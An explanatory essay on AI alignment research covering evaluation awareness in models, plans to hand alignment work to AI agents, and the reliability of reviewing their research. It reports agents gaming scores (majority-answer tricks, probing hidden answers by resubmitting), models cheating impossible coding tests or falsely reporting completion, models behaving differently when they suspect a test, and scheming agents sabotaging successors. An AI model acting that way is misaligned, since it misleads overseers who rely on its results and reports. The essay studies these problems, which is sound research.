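*Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), a Russian report, says that Anthropic added examples of correct behaviour to the training data and built special scenarios for reinforcement learning. Neither method required a theory of human reasoning. The models' improvement looks like a success for learning judgement from examples, but according to Clubic, the researchers have trouble explaining it and don't know how much of the models' caution comes from training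 and how much from suspicion.

凤凰网科技 reports, from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that in 96% of AISI's pre-release test runs, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Help Net Security adds that Mythos 5.2 and its twin Fable 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

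Developers want to know what a model does when it thinks its actions are real, and a test measures this only if the model doesn't recognize it as a test. If Mythos 5.2 had been as suspicious in Anthropic's sandboxes as it was in AISI's test, there would have been only 72 of the 1,800 scenarios (4%) in which it didn't consider that it might be in a test. It used outside material in about 56 of the 1,800 (3.1%). Anywhere from none to all of those 56 could have been among the 72, so the model could have used outside material in anywhere from zero to 78% of the scenarios it didn't suspect.

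The figures from Siren are more reassuring. The recent models raised the possibility of a test in at most 67% of scenarios and misused what they found in at most 1.6%. Out of 1,000 scenarios, then, they raised no suspicion in at least 330 and misused what they found in at most 16. Even if all 16 were among the 330, the misuse rate in scenarios without suspicion would be under 5%, far below the 25.8% for Mythos 5. On these figures, suspicion can't explain the whole improvement.

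That calculation assumes that the models write down every suspicion that they are being tested, and they may not. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without any written working, problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Such a model can presumably also suspect a test without writing that down. Anthropic has looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs of this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of being tested to some concrete choice in 43% of one set of audit records, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

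A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic tells its models that they may say when they suspect a test, but should act as if the consequences could be real. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, or even in which direction. The evidence is mixed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused more harmful requests in such tests, so awareness can make a model look safer than it is. But *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* quotes O'Rahilly as saying that Claude may keep to its limits better when it thinks a situation is real. A model that thinks it is in an exercise might see no harm in breaking out, in which case the 3.1% figure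 is too high.

Experiments could settle this. Testers can make tests harder to recognise. When AISI built a tool that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company, models considered much less often that they might be in a test. Testers can also compare suspicion in tests with suspicion in real work. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions. A smaller gap between those figures means that the test is more like ordinary use. Testers can also suppress the internal pattern that accompanies suspicion and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

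Empiricists also have to say beforehand what would count as a bad result. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asks which findings would have changed Anthropic's mind about the model's biological and cyber risks, and can't find a clear answer. A developer testing a model in sandboxes might decide to release it only if she can be 95% confident that it breaks out in fewer than 1% of the situations it takes to be real. If it never breaks out in 300 such situations, she has roughly that confidence. But if the model takes only 4% of her scenarios to be real, she must run about 7,500 to get 300, and she must be able to identify those 300. To do that, she needs to know what the model believes about its situation, which she couldn't learn from any theory of human reasoning.

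## Leaving the unsolved questions to AI systems

Someone can accept that alignment raises hard questions about belief, judgement and values and still deny that people have to answer them first. Christiano says AI has already automated mathematics, and he expects it to start automating AI research within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin). If so, AI systems may soon do alignment research, including its philosophical parts, better than the people who now do it. People would then only need to build systems good enough to take over the work.

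OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set out this plan in July 2023. Because people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, OpenAI aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast computing power. The team behind the plan later broke up, and Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, now heads alignment research at Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. He thinks it is much easier to build a model that does alignment research as well as people do, and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

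In the version Bowkis and colleagues describe, researchers first confirm that a present-day agent, Agent 0, is not scheming. They then use many copies of it to study its successor, Agent 1, and combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, they release Agent 1 and use it to assess Agent 2. People do less of the work in each round. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, so that its predecessor can do the research needed to align it.

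Small risks add up over many rounds. If each assessment has an independent 1% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of getting through 20 rounds without such a mistake is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A scheming agent could also sabotage the research on all its successors.

Some of the people who would carry out this plan don't think it is complete. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

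### How much of the research agents can do

According to *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A second OpenAI report with the same title, published in November 2026, estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. By type of work, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

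According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some of the rise may have come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. Infobae also reports that some researchers who worked on the first stage of training OpenAI's latest models said they had developed ideas for them in conversation with an agent. Those who worked on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

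For the September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is a reasonable way to count, but it makes the figures least informative about work whose success is hard to recognise.

Anthropic has tried the plan on alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment in which agents recovered 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy got a different, vague suggestion about where to start, because copies without one soon settled on the same few ideas. The agents developed their best method on a task about which chatbot answers people prefer. That method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems. Their second-best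 method worked on mathematics but worsened results on coding.

The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a math question was usually right, and had the strong model choose that answer. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge by reading. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting the set and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the entries.

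Anthropic says in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because a single number measures success. In a follow-up in August, its agents worked on ten alignment failures that public tests measure, such as deception and flattery, and closed 26% to 96% of the distance to a perfect score. On deception they averaged 85%. Methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%, but the researchers couldn't revise them after seeing results. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is the closest anyone has come to the step from Agent 0 to Agent 1. But Anthropic concedes that the tests only approximate what it cares about, and that it did not check whether the improvements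 survive further training on other tasks.

Agents have done much worse on research without a score to raise. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which researchers supplied the questions behind two of their unpublished papers. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the researchers, but soon dropped them because of poor or artificial data. When the agents reviewed their own drafts, they noticed many of the faults that the researchers later found, and responded by adding caveats. Two papers are a very small sample, the researchers knew that an AI had written them, and newer agents may do better. The result still fits the rest of the evidence, in which agents were good at raising a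 score but poor at deciding what was worth finding out.

### Why approval does not show that research is right

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines what happens if agents take over alignment research before anyone can train them to make good research decisions. Bowkis and colleagues assume that no agent is scheming. They also set aside the possibility that the research finds no solution, because people would then at least know they had failed. They worry that honest agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong.

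They first divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, but some fuzzy tasks, such as labelling photographs of cats, are still easy to supervise. The hard ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

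Alignment research contains many of these tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they want to know. They can run a coding test to check whether a change in training improves a model's code, but they can't find out whether a model would seize power by giving it the chance. Instead, they have to study indirect evidence, such as the model's answers to questions about honesty or the behaviour of a weaker model, and judge how much they can infer from it about the model they care about. They then have to combine many such results into one estimate.

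If she rewards an agent for judgements that reviewers approve, it will also learn the reviewers' errors, like the human simulator in the vault example, and she won't be able to detect those errors from the reviewers' approval.

Models already make errors of this general kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples, though newer models have since replaced both. The testers could count these failures because they knew that no honest solution existed. They would have no such check on a research question with no known answer, so an agent's report that it has found good evidence of safety may be false in the same way, without anyone being able to tell.

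Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI agents' research to be harder to find, for five reasons. One is that developers train agents to produce work that reviewers like, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. Another is that agents make mistakes that hardly any human would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to human work may not think to check the file names.

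The quantity of research is another problem. If reviewers catch nine mistakes in ten, they miss one in a project with ten mistakes and a hundred in a project with a thousand. They will catch a smaller share if they have to hurry. The agents' work also varies less than that of separate human teams, because the agents had the same training and share its faults. Finally, aligning a superintelligent system may depend on arguments that no human can follow, and reviewers would not find mistakes in these however long they looked.

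All five reasons are plausible, but nobody has yet compared how many mistakes survive review in equally difficult alignment research by humans and by AIs. Some features of research by AI agents should make mistakes easier to find. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out that human scientists usually publish only what worked, whereas agents automatically keep a record of every failed experiment. A reviewer can also run the same agent again on the same question, which she can't do with a human colleague.

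### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is careful. Suppose ten studies each indicate that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, but only if their errors are independent.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, the assumption is a theory that models behave as they do because training selects a character for them to play. If the theory is false, all ten studies fail, so the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%, which is 500 million times the figure the developer calculated. Adding ninety more studies that rely on the theory would not bring the chance below 5%.

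One study that doesn't rely on the theory would help much more. If it too has a 10% chance of error, and its errors are independent of whether the theory is true, the chance that the theory is false and this study is also wrong is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. So the developer needs to know which assumptions her studies share, which is harder than counting the studies. Two papers that use the same technique obviously both depend on it, but other shared assumptions may become visible only when something changes. For instance, a new model might learn to interfere with its own training, and every study that had ruled this out would fail at once.

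Anthropic's agents produced a small example of such overlap. In the experiment on flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. If that technique had a hidden fault, nearly all the proposals would have shared it. Asking the agents to look elsewhere might have helped, as different starting points did in the April experiment, but someone would first have had to notice that the proposals were alike.

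A developer might have an agent choose the few studies that matter most, because fewer studies have fewer hidden connections. But deciding which studies matter is another fuzzy task, and she would depend on the agent's judgement to do it.

### No second attempt

Science as a whole has survived a great deal of bad judgement. Physicists' belief in the ether, for example, did little harm before experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon it. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may learn of the mistake only after releasing it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think that agents must perform hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

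They see two ways of training agents to do this. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. If the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the substitute might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent could learn a lot about models this way. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will have learned to predict the results of bad tests. The developer can't discover this by checking the agent's work on the real task, because she can't judge that work.

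The other way is scalable oversight, such as debate. It breaks a hard judgement into pieces, but some of the pieces may be no easier to judge than the whole. For example, almost any safety assessment involves judging how relevant an experiment is to the new model, and experts will disagree about that. The pieces must also be put back together. Each piece of a safety assessment is a probability, so the conclusion doesn't simply follow from getting every piece right, as it does in a logical argument. A judge who combines the probabilities as if they were independent will repeat the mistake about the ten studies.

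Neither obstacle proves the approach impossible, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on both. One is to give agents and non-experts a research problem that was solved too recently for the agents to have learned the answer. Researchers could then assess the agents' judgement, at least on questions whose answers eventually became clear.

### Whether philosophy narrows the target

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptocurrency, has argued for years that the most difficult questions left to AI will be philosophical. In 2019 he reasoned that a good long-term future seems to depend on right answers to many hard questions, such as which beings matter morally and what is good for them. He could see only a few ways of getting those answers, even if everything else about AI goes well. People might work out the answers beforehand and build them into AI systems. They might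 come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into the systems instead. The systems might learn philosophy by imitating people. Or everybody might agree to stop at some point and take as long as necessary to think. Dai considered each of these difficult, and concluded that only a small share of the possible outcomes of powerful AI would count as success.

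How much philosophy people need to settle before building an AI system depends on whether they can correct their mistakes later. Suppose they decide that certain computer programs can't suffer, run billions of them, and turn out to be wrong. If they find out within a year, they will have done something terrible, but they can stop. If they have already handed the decision to systems that will never reconsider it, the harm may never end. Wei Dai's argument is strongest for decisions that people can't take back, and it gives no reason to settle every philosophical question before building an assistant that books train tickets.

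Wei Dai's other worry is about the order in which AI systems acquire their abilities. In an interview, Forethought, a research organisation, asked him whether the wisdom of leading systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. It might, because a developer can train a model on millions of programs and let a computer check whether each one works, but no computer can check an essay on ethics. A civilisation could then have systems that invent powerful technologies every month but are no better than people at advising whether to use them. Wei Dai also fears that it will be easier to make a system seem good at philosophy than to make it good at it, which would give people false confidence. Bowkis and colleagues have the same worry about a different subject, but philosophy provides even less feedback.

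This is why he calls for work on metaphilosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he describes how his work on decision theory led him to wonder where such theories come from and what philosophers are doing when they look for them. He admits that he has made little progress alone, and asks why almost nobody else is interested. In the discussion *Why do you think this work has less value than solving philosophical problems in AI safety?*, one researcher told him that he works far better with a definite line of attack, and that the many responses to his own short pieces on the growth of AI systems help him find the next one. Human researchers also seem to drift towards subjects on which they get feedback.

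Wei Dai's position comes close to the priority claim, though it concerns only one kind of human reasoning. He holds that we can't safely leave philosophy to machines until we know what makes philosophical reasoning good. The history of mathematics counts against this. Euclid proved theorems around 300 BC, but nobody had an adequate formal theory of proof until Gottlob Frege published one in 1879. For more than two thousand years, people recognised good proofs and taught others to produce them without being able to say exactly what a proof was. A defender of Wei Dai can reply that mathematicians mostly agreed about which proofs were good. Philosophers agree much less, so a machine that learned from them would also learn their disagreements.

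Others think these problems are too hard to solve before very powerful AI arrives. Philosophers have argued about some of them for centuries, and if such AI arrives within ten years, a few more research projects are unlikely to settle them in time. Some conclude that AI will have to help, since nobody else can finish the work. Wei Dai, who also calls for work on metaphilosophy, instead concludes that the best plan is to pause or stop AI development, with better AI philosophy as part of a second-best plan.

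### Capability and disposition

Carlsmith thinks that avoiding the worst outcomes takes little philosophy. He divides the remaining problem, getting AI systems to do philosophy as people would want, into capability and disposition. A system has the capability if it can work out how people would extend their concepts to a new case, and the disposition if it actually extends them that way when it acts. A lawyer who knows what her client would want but advises something else because it pays her better has the capability but not the disposition.

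Carlsmith expects the capability to come by default with sufficiently advanced AI. A superintelligent system deciding whether a new form of influence was manipulation could predict how humans would judge it after careful thought, but it might not care about their judgment. He therefore regards disposition as the main challenge. He sees it as a version of the problem alignment researchers already have in getting a system to do its best work on tasks they find hard to evaluate.

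This doesn't answer Wei Dai's worry that the capability may arrive after people need it, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it does. Carlsmith agrees that developers might want to speed up its development, because they will rely on earlier systems for safety work. The two also agree that philosophy is unusually hard to grade. If an agent makes predictions about technology, researchers can test its methods on shorter forecasts or on older ones whose outcomes they know. In ethics they can observe what people come to agree on, but people may agree on something false.

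It can also be hard to tell a lack of capability from a lack of disposition. The agents whose papers the experts rejected had some of the capability, since they found many of the faults when they reviewed their own work, but they added caveats instead of starting again. Perhaps they couldn't think of anything better to do, or perhaps their training had rewarded a finished paper more than a good one. A developer would need a different remedy in each case. She will face the same uncertainty when an agent's philosophical answer seems poor, but without an expert who already knows what the answer should have been.

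The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One argument is that evolution never selected our ancestors for philosophy, yet people know some philosophical truths, so systems deliberately trained to think clearly should do better. This assumes that we know such truths, which a sceptic about moral knowledge would dispute.

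One proposal in the essay is that human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason and use the grades to train better ones. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This can work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. But every round of grading has the weakness that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because graders also admire brilliant arguments that are wrong.

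Another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several systems to reason in different ways, with some relying more on intuitions about cases, for example, and others on simple general principles. Developers would find out which systems do best at science, forecasting and other subjects with checkable answers, and then trust those systems on questions whose answers nobody can check. This would give developers evidence about the systems, but two ways of reasoning can do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about whether it is wrong to experiment on pigs. Developers couldn't use the forecasting results to choose between them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for points on which the best systems agree, which is sensible as long as they don't agree merely because they learned from the same books.

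### Proofs and questions without a checker

Delegation works best in mathematics. If an agent writes a proof in a formal language, a small program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the ones before. A mathematician can then trust the result without understanding how the agent found the proof, even if the proof is very long, or the agent is dishonest and knows what humans find convincing.

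Someone still has to make sure that the agent has proved the right thing. Suppose an agent proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the correct order. The checker accepts the proof, but a program that throws away every item and returns an empty list also meets this condition. A person has to notice that the statement being proved should also require the program to keep all the items. This is easy for sorting, but nobody knows how to write the statement for "this system will not manipulate its users".

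Many scientific tasks lie in between. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* (2026) describes agents that rewrote old programs used by biologists. One new program gave the same result as the original for 99.8% of short stretches of yeast DNA. Checking it against the original could show that the two behaved alike, but not that the original was right. Across eight such projects, the agents worked quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether their results were scientifically correct, and much of the human work moved from writing code to verifying it.

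For many philosophical questions, there isn't even an old program to compare with. A checker can confirm that a moral conclusion follows from its premises, which would catch some bad arguments. But people who disagree about experiments on pigs usually do so because they start from different premises or weigh them differently, not because one of them has made a mistake in logic. A checker can't determine which premises they should accept.

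### Who judges the research

If AI agents take over alignment research, people will no longer have to design every experiment or work out every argument, but they will still have to decide what to believe. How long they should keep doing so is disputed. In the December 2026 blog post *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi reports that Leike denies wanting to hand control to AI, and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to keep control with the help of AI monitors. Zvi doubts that anyone has a plan for achieving this. Whoever is right, people must at least decide whether to trust the first agents they give the work to, and on which questions.

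For now, this decision is easier than doing the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with the ideas themselves. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest also training agents to produce ideas that people can follow. That would help only if people can distinguish an idea they understand from one that only feels clear.

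Developers can measure how well people judge such research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them. Software engineers have long used a similar method to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Suppose the agent hides 40 errors, and the second team finds 30 of them, or three-quarters, along with 60 errors that the agent didn't plant. If the team also found three-quarters of the unplanted errors, the papers contained 80 of those, and 20 remain unfound.

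This estimate depends on the assumption that planted and unplanted errors are equally easy to find. Training on human approval tends to make that assumption false, because the unplanted errors are the ones that people like these reviewers have already missed. If the reviewers find only 30% of unplanted errors, the 60 they found came from a total of 200, and 140 remain. The developer can't tell from the count alone whether the assumption holds. She also needs to know which kinds of error people tend to miss and whether the agents' training favours those kinds.

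So delegation moves the need to understand human judgement from the original questions to the review of the answers. It also makes some of that understanding easier to gain. A test of whether a reviewer finds a planted error has a clear result, and agents could run thousands of these tests, varying the length of the papers, the type of error and the time allowed. A laboratory could begin now, without a theory of belief, but it would have to keep the results out of the agents' training data so that agents don't learn how to get past reviewers.
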